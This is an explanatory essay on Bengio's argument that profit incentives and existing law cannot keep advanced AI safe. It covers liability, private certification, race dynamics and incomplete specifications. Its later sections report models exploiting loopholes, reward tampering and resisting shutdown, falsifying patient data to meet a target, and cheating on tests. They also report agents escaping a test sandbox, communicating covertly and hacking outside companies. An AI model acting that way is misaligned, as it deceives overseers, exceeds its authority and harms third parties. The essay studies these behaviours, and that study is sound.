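# Bengio on whether corporate incentives and existing law will keep AI safe

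## What does Bengio argue, and against whom?

Yoshua Bengio is a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and the founder of Mila, an AI research institute. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. Since 2023 he has publicly warned that such systems could cause a catastrophe. He chaired an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, and in June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal organisation with $40 million from philanthropic backers. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), LawZero is meant to build an alternative kind of AI that serves the public interest. Bengio was still pressing for public control of AI in October 2026, when he signed an open letter covered in Nichols's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua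 Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026).

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, an essay posted on his website on 9 July 2024, Bengio replies to people who see no need to worry about AI, or no use in acting on the worry. He sorts their reasons under thirteen headings. Some people think human-level AI is impossible or centuries off, some expect it to be kind, and some fear losing ground to China. The fifth heading, which he answers in two paragraphs, is for those who think that companies will design only well-behaved AI and that existing laws are enough. Like the rest of the essay, his answer is mostly about AI more capable than anything that existed in 2024. This includes AGI, which would be as good as human experts at basically any cognitive task, and ASI, which would be well beyond them.

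In all thirteen replies, Bengio holds that anyone who concludes there is nothing to worry about should have very strong evidence. His reasons are that the worst outcomes include human extinction and that nobody yet knows how to make an AGI or ASI behave as its developers intend. He denies that this is a version of Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs any probability, however small. He argues that the probabilities here are not tiny, citing a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher estimated a 5% chance of AI causing extinction-level harm.

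This standard makes Bengio's task in the fifth reply fairly easy, because he only has to show that the case for trusting companies is less than very strong, not that they will build dangerous AI. A reader who thinks delay would also do grave harm, because advanced AI might cure diseases, could reject the standard and find the reply much less decisive. Bengio addresses that worry under another heading, saying he would accept a somewhat later cure for cancer in return for research on keeping AI under control.

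### The objection

Bengio opposes the view that companies that want to make money already have good reason to build safe AI, so no new regulator is needed. On this view, customers leave a company whose products hurt them, and victims can sue and make the company pay.

Bengio's reply names no one who holds this view. The essay mentions LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, only at the start, as a friend with whom Bengio had often debated. But LeCun had made the first half of the objection at a press event in Paris in June 2023, where he said, "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it" (Taylor 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He added that nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, and that engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable. VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio clash* describes an argument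 between the two on Facebook that October, in which LeCun said that a great deal of money was already going into making AI safe.

This is different from claiming that AI poses no threat. A commenter made the distinction under *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an earlier argument of LeCun's. On the commenter's reading, LeCun expects people to see the danger and stop, so the disagreement is about how much warning they will get and how reliably a company like Meta would stop.

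On the part of the objection that concerns existing law, LeCun told an interviewer that firms using AI in a field such as pharmaceuticals will have to follow the strict rules already in force there, according to TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one*. The policy analyst Adam Thierer relies on the courts instead. An article in the libertarian magazine Reason quotes his list of remedies, which includes negligence and product liability (a maker's or seller's liability for harm done by a defective product). It also quotes his argument that judge-made law adapts to new technologies and gives innovators an incentive to make them safer. The article puts the cost of the American system of injury lawsuits at $443 billion in 2020, against an estimated $1.927 trillion for federal regulation. Those totals cover the whole economy and leave out benefits, so they explain a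 general preference for courts over agencies but are weak evidence about AI.

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, and a court decides on it after the harm. Negligence is liability that arises only if the defendant failed to take reasonable care, which the research institute LawAI explains in a post as the care a reasonable person would take in similar circumstances. A driver who hits a pedestrian is negligent if they were reading a text message, but not if they were watching the road and had no chance to brake. Under strict liability, the defendant must pay even if they took reasonable care, as the keeper of a tiger must when it mauls someone despite a good cage.

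In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give wild animals and explosives stored in a populated area as examples of strict liability. They also point out that American negligence law already applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, so the objection has some basis. But they think it unwise to rely entirely on companies' self-regulation, and if they had to choose between lawsuits and a regulator, they would probably choose the regulator.

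### Bengio's reply, step by step

Bengio begins with the objector's questions. Why would engineers not design only safe AI, and shouldn't corporations prefer it? He does not deny that they would, but he says problems arise when safety diverges from profit or from a company culture such as "move fast and break things". As evidence he mentions fossil fuel companies, the drug thalidomide and unnamed research in economics. These examples show that profit and public safety *can* diverge, which is all he needs to meet his standard of proof, but they do not establish how far the two diverge in AI. A company that habitually releases products too early may well lose money by doing so, so showing that safety is profitable would not answer his point about culture.

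He then turns to what developers believe. The uncertainty about future risks is so large that a group of developers can easily convince themselves that they will find a good enough solution in time. Nobody in this story has to be greedy or callous. It is also the most direct answer to LeCun, whose rule only works for people who *realize* that a system is unsafe. Bengio had made the point a year earlier in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, published eleven days after the Paris event, where LeCun's sentence appears word for word as one of the questions. People may fail to see the danger, he answered there, or may see it and take the risk all the same. His example was the first atomic bomb test in 1945, which went ahead despite uncertainty about whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. (It did not, so the example is one of people accepting a terrible risk, not of their suffering for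 it.)

Bengio has since offered himself as an example. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to AI researchers, he admits that he long played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that the risks were remote and that others would find fixes in time. He was a professor then, with no product to ship, and a company salary and a release date would, if anything, make such motivated reasoning stronger. His account makes the motivated reasoning easy to believe in, but one person's experience doesn't show how common it is inside companies.

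Bengio says laws exist to deal with both the wishful thinking and the conflict between a company's interests and what he calls "the externality of global risks". An externality is a harm that an activity causes to people who don't profit from it, as when a bar owner makes money by playing loud music until three in the morning and keeps the neighbours awake. Laws can correct this, but teams of lawyers find loopholes, ways to satisfy the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Bengio thinks an ASI, which would be smarter than the best legal team, would very likely find loopholes both in the law and in the instructions that people give it to prevent harm.

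Here Bengio moves from whether the law can control companies to whether anyone's rules can control an AI, including the rules of a company that sincerely wants a safe product. He treats the two as one problem because it is hard to draft a contract that binds an agent as intended, whether the agent is a person, a corporation or an AI. The comparison is reasonable, but a reader could accept one half of the argument without the other. Someone might think that companies behave quite well and still doubt that they can control an ASI.

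LeCun finds reassurance in the same comparison with laws that worries Bengio. In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, he proposed building AI systems that cannot, by construction, produce an output that breaks certain fixed guardrails. He said choosing the guardrails would not be as difficult as people make out, because it is "somewhat similar to designing laws for people".

A defender of existing law can reply that loopholes are normal and that legislatures close them. Bengio agrees that this happens with corporations, but says in a single sentence that he doubts society would get many chances to do it with an ASI. His doubt matters because LeCun's favourite precedent, aviation, depends on having many chances. LeCun told TIME that airliners became safe through decades of fine-tuning, and the magazine's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died in the process. Aviation could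 survive losses on that scale and learn from each crash. If a first serious failure of an ASI left people unable to correct it, the precedent would not apply. Bengio does not argue here that a first failure would be like that.

Finally, Bengio argues that the root of the problem is that people cannot give an AI a formal and complete specification of what is unacceptable. They can give it only an approximate one, presumably in ordinary language, and an AI that finds its goal hard to reach within those limits will tend to look for interpretations of them that let it reach the goal.

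### What the reply leaves out

Thierer's version of the objection relies on lawsuits, but Bengio's two paragraphs mention neither liability nor insurance. This is a real gap, because the point about loopholes applies best to rules with fixed wording, and negligence law has much less wording to exploit. In a negligence case, a court looks back at the harm and asks whether the company took reasonable care, and an ingenious reading of the instructions by the company's AI would be a poor defence. To answer Thierer, Bengio would need to discuss harms so large or irreversible that no later payment could put them right. He comes near this only in the sentence about how many rounds society would get.

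He does not mention competition there either, though it is prominent elsewhere in the essay. In the introduction he describes a race towards AGI among private companies and other entities, driven by many separate interests. Under the heading for people who want to speed AI up, he develops an idea that the fifth reply only touches on. For very rich individuals and technology lobbies, the risks of AI are an externality, which everyone bears and which can be profitable to ignore. A company might therefore take a risk knowingly, and not only because self-deception keeps it from seeing the risk. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) discuss competition most plainly in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Science published in May 2024. They warn that without stronger oversight companies may seek an edge by "cutting corners on safety".

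### What he would put in place of trust

Bengio set out his main proposal seven months before the essay, in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), his statement to a US Senate forum on 6 December 2023. He asked governments to treat a potentially dangerous AI system as unsafe until its developer has shown otherwise with scientific evidence, as they do with a new drug. The developer would have to do this both before full training and before release, and government could stop either one. The regulator would also hold an off-switch, because a developer profiting from a system may not want to turn it off. Bengio did not want officials to have to discover what is wrong with a model. He reasoned that if companies must prove safety, they will pay for the research that makes proof possible.

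The proposal fits his diagnosis that developers tend to persuade themselves, since it has somebody else judge the evidence. It is also more drastic than the comparison with drugs suggests. Drug companies have clinical trials, an accepted way of showing that a product is safe enough, but Bengio's premise is that no such method exists for AGI. His rule would therefore forbid the most capable systems until researchers find one. He would probably accept that, since he told the Senate forum that uncontrollable AI must never be built. The burden would be lighter for weaker systems. In the Science paper, Bengio and colleagues ask for "safety cases", structured arguments with evidence that a system will stay within set limits, and note that these are easier to make when a system cannot do much.

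The essay presents these proposals under a different heading, for readers who think it is too late to regulate. Bengio favours laws that state principles and let the regulator adapt them, as with the US Federal Aviation Administration. He gives the pace of change as his reason, but such laws would also offer less fixed wording to exploit. He also suggests that private non-profit organisations could compete to design better tests, which would make up for governments' lack of expertise. Governments could require AI companies to give board seats to civil society, independent scientists and the international community to counter the conflict between profit and the public good.

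California's SB 1047, the bill he backed that summer, would have required much less. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and their developers would have had to assess the risks, carry out basic safety tests and keep the ability to shut down models under their control. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would also have had to give their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model under their direct control did harm or put the public in imminent danger. In August, Bengio argued in Fortune's *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024) that society cannot let corporations "grade their own homework" and that legal duties would put competitors on an equal footing. He acknowledged that the bill relied on developers'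 assessments of their own models, which is in some tension with his argument, and called it a bare minimum. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by the danger of their use, but agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before it acted.

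## Do companies have enough reason of their own to build safe AI?

Bengio accepts that a company would rather build safe AI than dangerous AI if the two were equally profitable. Optimists think they are already close to equally profitable, and Anthropic is their best example. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, reports that the company's focus on safety helped it win large corporate customers. Many of the steps it took against catastrophic risks also made its models more reliable and easier to control, which most businesses want. A bank that gives an AI access to its accounts, for example, wants it to do only what it was told.

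The optimists' other argument is that a disaster would ruin the company responsible. In October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before first selling shares to the public. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than any single insurer, or perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. If insurance could not cover the damage, the company has even more reason to prevent the disaster.

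Both points are sound, but they cover only part of the danger. Customers soon notice when a model botches an invoice, but they can't easily tell whether it would help a stranger build a weapon, and they have little reason to pay extra for one that won't. They also have no influence over what happens before a model goes on sale. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Citing Anthropic's prospectus, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that four of the company's models also broke into real systems during tests.

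Customers pay for capability as well as safety. The commentator Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus, that Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, yet the company lost ground to OpenAI and others. Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to the practical quality of its models. According to Mills, Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on having the most capable models, and that capabilities might therefore advance faster than its safety measures. Companies list almost anything that could go wrong in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely this is, but it does show that Anthropic recognises the conflict.

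Refusing business on principle can also be expensive. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump announced that the whole federal government would stop using Anthropic's models, and the Department of War labelled the company a national security risk. Anthropic was still fighting the label in court in October, and it warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere, according to Nolan.

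### Ball's private regulators

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposes a plan that would keep much of the market's flexibility without relying on companies' goodwill. Under the plan, set out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), a government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers once a year. Joining would be voluntary. Developers that join and pass the audits would get a safe harbour, which stops victims from suing them in tort (the law of wrongful injury) over harm users cause by misusing their models. A developer would lose this protection if it were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

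Ball offers the safe harbour because he thinks lawsuits are a poor way to govern misuse of such a general technology. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and intelligence has far more uses than a telephone. He would keep developers liable for what their systems do while the developers themselves are running them, for example if a model escaped from a test and began defrauding people. He would also consider limiting the safe harbour to smaller harms, such as incidents with less than $500 million in property damage.

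Ball shares Bengio's hope that outside specialists can supply the expertise governments lack. In Bengio's 2024 essay, non-profit evaluators would compete to find problems on behalf of a regulator that could stop a release. Ball's evaluators would instead compete for developers' business, on cost as well as quality, and a developer that disliked all of them could carry on without the safe harbour.

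This invites a conflict of interest. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that a certifier that depends on developers for its income has a reason to be lenient. Ball anticipated the problem. If a certifier proves negligent, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer it certified then loses the safe harbour, so a careful company would avoid a lax certifier. The threat is serious, but officials might hesitate to strip several large companies of protection because of one company's failure, and in Ball's example they act only after a major harm.

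Other versions fix parts of this. Ball took much of his inspiration from Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets*, which would require companies to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. In Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, a common fund chooses and pays the assessors, so no company hires its own. With both changes, Ball's scheme would come close to Bengio's.

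Legislators have begun to try the idea. AI Frontiers describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026 that would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors. A California bill with a liability shield failed, but Connecticut passed a pilot scheme in which certification helps a company in court without fully protecting it. The pilot is too new to show whether certifiers paid by developers will be strict.

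### Fossil fuels and thalidomide

Besides research in economics, Bengio offers two historical examples of profit working against the public, each supporting a different part of his argument. Fossil fuels are the clearer case of an externality. An oil company and its customers have little reason to stop trading because both gain from each sale, while people around the world, many not yet born, bear the damage to the climate.

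An AI developer's staff and shareholders have a personal reason for caution that an oil executive lacks, because an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill them too. Still, they would bear only a tiny share of the total loss, and they stand to collect a large share of the profit if all goes well. They can also tell themselves that the catastrophe may never happen, which oil executives can less easily say of global warming because emissions are already causing it.

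Bengio cites thalidomide as an example of how drug companies behaved "before the FDA", but the US Food and Drug Administration was decades old when the drug went on sale in West Germany in 1957. Since 1938, American law had required manufacturers to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey found the evidence inadequate and withheld approval. By the end of 1961, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thousands of children were affected in countries that had allowed its sale, but few in the United States, although the company had given samples to doctors there.

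The corrected story supports Bengio's argument better than his own version does. The drug and the profit motive were the same on both sides of the Atlantic, but in the United States an official could refuse permission to sell it. The company had to show that thalidomide was safe, so Kelsey could block it without proving that it was dangerous. Bengio wants the same rule for AI. One rightly blocked drug does not prove that approval rules do more good than harm, because they also delay good drugs.

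### Why careful firms might race anyway

Neither example involves competition, which gives companies a further reason to take risks. In a simple game that shows how, two firms each choose to be careful or fast. The numbers, invented for illustration, are their profits, with Firm A's first.

| | Firm B is careful | Firm B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is careful** | 5, 5 | 1, 8 |
| **Firm A is fast** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

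If B is careful, A earns 8 by going fast and 5 by being careful. If B goes fast, A earns 3 by going fast and 1 by being careful. A earns more by going fast either way, and the same is true for B. So both go fast and earn 3 each, although they would have earned 5 each if both had been careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Optimists reply that a disaster would hurt the firm that caused it. Let D be a fast firm's expected loss from a disaster, which is the probability of the disaster multiplied by what the firm would lose. A fast firm now earns 8 − D against a careful rival and 3 − D against a fast one. If D is more than 3, being careful is better whatever the rival does, and the dilemma disappears. If D is less than 2, both firms still race. If D is between 2 and 3, each firm prefers the opposite of what its rival does, so one races while the other is careful.

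So the optimists could be right, but only if the loss is very large. If going fast carries a 1% chance of disaster, the firm will slow down only if it stands to lose more than 300, or sixty times what it earns when both firms are careful. The firm also acts on the probability it believes in. If its managers persuade themselves that the chance is one in a thousand, the loss has to exceed 3,000 before they slow down.

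A global catastrophe would also hurt the careful firm. Suppose that each firm that goes fast adds an expected cost of 1.8 to *both* firms. Against a careful rival, a firm still gets 6.2 by going fast, compared with 5 by being careful. Against a fast rival, it gets −0.6 by going fast and −0.8 by being careful. Both firms therefore race, and both end up worse off than if neither had built AI.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result with a fuller model. In it, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put more into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though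 the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

The Chicago model is more hopeful than the two-firm game in one respect. In the game, if a firm promises to be careful, its rival exploits it. In the Chicago model, firms can adjust their speed by degrees, and if one convincingly commits to moving more slowly, its rivals should slow down too, and they can all gain. Making the promise convincing is difficult, but it is easier if someone else can enforce it.

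The study's policy conclusions are less convenient for Bengio. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra money on safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Bengio worries about AI concentrating power in a few hands, so he would presumably want strong public control over those firms. He might prefer another of the study's options, a cautious, government-backed project.

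All these results assume that money spent on safety is money not spent on speed. Anthropic's success with corporate customers suggests that this is partly wrong, because some safety work also improves the product. The model fits best where safety work protects outsiders and customers wouldn't notice if it were missing. It is theoretical and includes no measurements of how real companies divide their budgets.

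### What companies did in 2026

Many people inside the companies describe a situation much like the game. In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to back an international system that could slow AI development. Axios counted more than 1,200 signatures, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from slowing down alone.

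Anthropic's conduct was consistent with this. In February it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and in June it called for a globally coordinated way to pause. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the company will accept outside evaluators on its premises but will not slow down unless the whole industry does. It also expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to build AI that improves itself.

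Such appeals are easy to make, and they may be self-interested. Bueno de Mesquita points out that a firm can want rules for everyone because common rules relieve it of the pressure to cut back on safety. If that is their motive, the appeals are sincere, and they support Bengio, because the companies are asking for rules that the optimists call unnecessary. But companies do not always support the rules that legislators propose. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the New York legislator Alex Bores points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI may have had reasonable objections to the details, but a company that mainly feared being bound alone should have had less reason to oppose a rule that also bound its rivals.

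The best evidence that companies do have enough reason is OpenAI's decision, at its own expense, not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more inclined to exceed its instructions, according to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual event for developers, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI had also paused parts of its model development after the July break-ins, and no law required either decision.

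These decisions are evidence against the simplest account of the race, in which no company ever gives up an advantage. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so safety and profit favoured roughly the same choice here. OpenAI planned to keep using the same underlying model for later versions. It also kept selling its existing model, GPT-6 Astra, although the UK's AI Security Institute had just reported that Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

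Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but thinks no private company should make it, because the next company may choose differently. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI were behind, and each had a strong reason to release whatever it had. One company's restraint protects the public only if its rivals also show restraint. OpenAI's other voluntary safeguards were less advanced. In September it was still working on a formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public, and Ball, by then its head of strategic futures, told Axios that the lack of one was "the big issue".

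### Do developers talk themselves into it?

Bengio's argument about self-persuasion applies even to a company with no rivals. In his open letter of 8 October 2026, Bengio admits to his own motivated reasoning and asks safety-minded employees to leave the leading AI companies. He quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, describing an "atmosphere of almost resignation" there. According to Coxon, former colleagues accept that the race is happening and try to do their own part of it safely, even if they think there is a decent chance it ends in disaster.

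This testimony comes from someone who left in protest, and it differs from the wishful thinking in Bengio's 2024 essay, where developers convince themselves that they will find a solution in time. Coxon's colleagues seem to doubt that they will, but carry on. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, Axios reports. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. So these people keep working even though they don't think the danger is negligible.

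They may instead be persuading themselves about their own role. According to Bengio's letter, each American company believes that it must develop the technology first because it alone would use it morally. The companies cannot all be right, and any that is mistaken has made a mistake that lets it continue its work. This is better evidence of bias than one man's confession, though it relies on Bengio's summary of what his opponents think. A more innocent explanation is that people tend to join the company they already consider the most responsible, so every company would be full of people who believe in it even if nobody's job had biased their judgement.

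Psychologists have found in many experiments that people are less critical of evidence that favours what they want, so Bengio's suspicion is reasonable. It is harder to tell how strong this effect is inside AI companies. The fact that they race doesn't show it, because firms in the Chicago model race even when they judge the risks without bias. A better test would compare companies' written risk assessments with what later happened, or with the judgements of outsiders who saw the same evidence. If the companies' errors were mostly optimistic, and more so just before a launch, self-persuasion would be the likely explanation. OpenAI made one such optimistic error when it thought the test environment its agents escaped from was secure, but a single mistake could also be due to carelessness.

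## Can rules be written that a very capable AI will not get around?

Bengio thinks that even a company that has no rivals, does not deceive itself, and sincerely wants a safe ASI could fail to build one, because it could not write down everything the ASI must avoid. He calls the AI's main goal G and its necessarily incomplete safety specification S. The gaps in S don't matter if the AI can easily reach G under every reading of S. Otherwise, the AI has to search harder and is likely to find plans that satisfy some reading of S but defeat its purpose.

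In an example with invented figures, a firm that owes $10 million in tax tells an AI agent to reduce the bill to a target "without breaking the law". The agent finds three plans.

| Plan | Tax bill | Is it lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tax reliefs that the firm had overlooked | $8 million | Yes, on any reading |
| Sell the firm's brand to a subsidiary in a tax haven, then pay the subsidiary to use it | $5 million | By the letter, though a court might disregard the sale |
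| Split the firm into thousands of companies, each too small to have to report its profits | $1 million | Each company obeys the letter, and the reporting rule stops working |

If the agent always picks the most clearly lawful plan that meets the target, it claims the reliefs when the target is $8 million. At $6 million the reliefs are too small, so it sells the brand. At $2 million it has to split up the firm. Only the target has changed, so the agent is no more dishonest at $2 million than at $8 million. A good accountant given the $2 million target would also consider telling the client that it can't properly be met, and much depends on whether an AI would do the same.

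The argument applies only when G is hard to reach, and it isn't obvious that a smarter AI would face that situation more often. It would see more honest solutions as well as more loopholes. However, people will give a smarter AI harder goals, and an open-ended goal never becomes easy. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a thought experiment in which an AI that knows all the world's laws and financial data receives the goal "maximum profit legally". Some of the loopholes it used would probably be too obscure for anyone to notice, so legislatures could not close them.

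### Incomplete contracts

Bengio's comparison between instructing an AI and drafting a contract has a history in economics. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, start from the ideal of a complete contract, which would fix an agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one in practice, because people can't imagine every circumstance, thinking through all the ones they can imagine would take too much work, and courts can't verify some of what matters. Even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

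AI designers face the same limits when they write a reward function, the formula that scores an AI's behaviour during training. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game. The system learned to collect points by circling a group of targets, and it never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider such errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

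This supports Bengio's claim that the drafting problem is "generally intractable". But people do business under incomplete contracts every day, because law and custom fill the gaps with implied terms. A buyer needn't pay for rotten peas, even if the contract doesn't mention rot. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on AI that could fill gaps as people do. However, an AI could learn the custom without acquiring a human supplier's reasons to honour it, such as a reputation to protect, a fear of lawsuits and perhaps a conscience.

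### Reward tampering and instrumental goals

Bengio mentions two kinds of loophole that researchers had already studied. The first arises in reinforcement learning, where a grader, often automated, scores an AI's attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever scored well. An AI that aims at high scores could earn them by doing the task or by taking control of the scoring, which is called reward tampering. Bengio adds that an AI that had seized its reward mechanism would need to keep it, and so would have a reason to stop people from switching the AI off, even though nobody had given it a goal of self-preservation.

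Instrumental goals are subgoals that help with almost any main goal. The tax agent can't finish its work if someone turns it off halfway, and it would do better if it controlled the firm's accounts or could influence the tax inspector. An AI with a harmless goal may therefore seek power, and an incomplete S is unlikely to rule out every way of gaining it.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether training makes a model prioritize what the grader rewards over what its developers want, which would be an early stage of the first problem. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents in which the reverse is true. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking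 an explicit promise to be honest.

A late version of OpenAI's o3 model broke the promise 87% of the time when it had read that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when it had read that the grader rewards honesty. For a version from earlier in the same training run, the figures were 40% and 24%, so what the model had read about the grader affected its behavior much more later in training. Neither version had received safety training, and neither tampered with anything. Højmark and colleagues mention seizing the reward process only as a possible extreme result of such a tendency.

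### Understanding a rule and caring about it

The boat-racing system had no concept of a race. Language models do, but that does not ensure that they will follow a rule as its author meant it. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, told models to keep as many objects as possible, such as gold rings, but also to comply with a user, who then asked for "some" of them. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. When asked separately whether the user wanted one object or more than one, it answered correctly every time.

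They also tested an ambiguous tax rule of the form "A and B or C", where the rate depends on how the conditions are grouped. Larger models tended to choose whichever grouping gave the lower rate. This looks like the tax agent's behavior, but many of the models also predicted that the government would prefer the client to pay less, so the task may not have presented them with a conflict. A card game with the same ambiguity avoided this problem and produced a similar pattern. Even so, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that exploited the ambiguity most, missed many chances to do so. The models are also old, and in the ring experiment the loophole served another instruction the model had received, so it may have been choosing between conflicting instructions.

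Newer models sometimes break a rule outright. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models in 40 scenarios where a performance target conflicted with legal, ethical or safety limits. In one, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model decided without evidence that 25 other patients' laboratory results were data-entry errors, and overwrote them. The rate of intentional violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Models often judged their own conduct unethical when they reviewed it later.

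Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models buy supplies for a company under an environmental regulation. Suppliers that met the standard cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the rule was a plain command, with no mention of penalties and no other pressure, ten of the twelve models obeyed it every time. When the researchers added that audits were unlikely and the fine was small, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, as though the model were treating the fine as a price. Across all the experiments, models mentioned the regulation in 96% of the cases where they violated it.

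These results suggest that incomplete specification is only part of the problem. The purchasing agents could cite the rule, and the trial recruiter's instructions limited it to patients who met the medical criteria. Even a perfect specification would not help if a model understands a rule but gives it too little weight. An imperfect specification could be enough if the model gave enough weight to the rule's *purpose*.

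Better wording does help, though. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks whose automatic tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. The instructions also forbade changing the tests. Some models left the tests alone but redefined what "equal" meant in their own programs, so that a wrong answer would count as right. On a simpler set of tasks, an instruction to stop and report faulty tests cut cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5 from 92% to 1%. On more realistic tasks, stricter wording cut it only from 66% to 54%, but letting the model hand an impossible task to a human cut it to 9%. That option reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

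### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents had no such way out in the cybersecurity test that led to the July 2026 break-ins. One of the companies they hacked was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran with fewer safeguards than customers' versions have. They were supposed to work separately and offline, but they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, and some entered Hugging Face's systems in search of answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident, 93% were among those 198.

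So the trouble came mostly from tasks where the agents couldn't reach G honestly, as Bengio would expect. Patching didn't work well either. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the internal service that the agents had been misusing, but the agents soon found new ways to communicate and get online.

The incident fits the other half of his argument less well, because the agents were hardly following their instructions to the letter. One observed that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued. Another waited until a fellow agent posted a go-ahead, which it treated as permission. Some refused to take part. Most already had the correct answer to their task but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. In many cases this belief kept them working on the break-in for days.

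The test conditions made all this more likely. OpenAI later found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure on the same test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. This finding is reassuring about ChatGPT but less reassuring about the tests that developers run before release.

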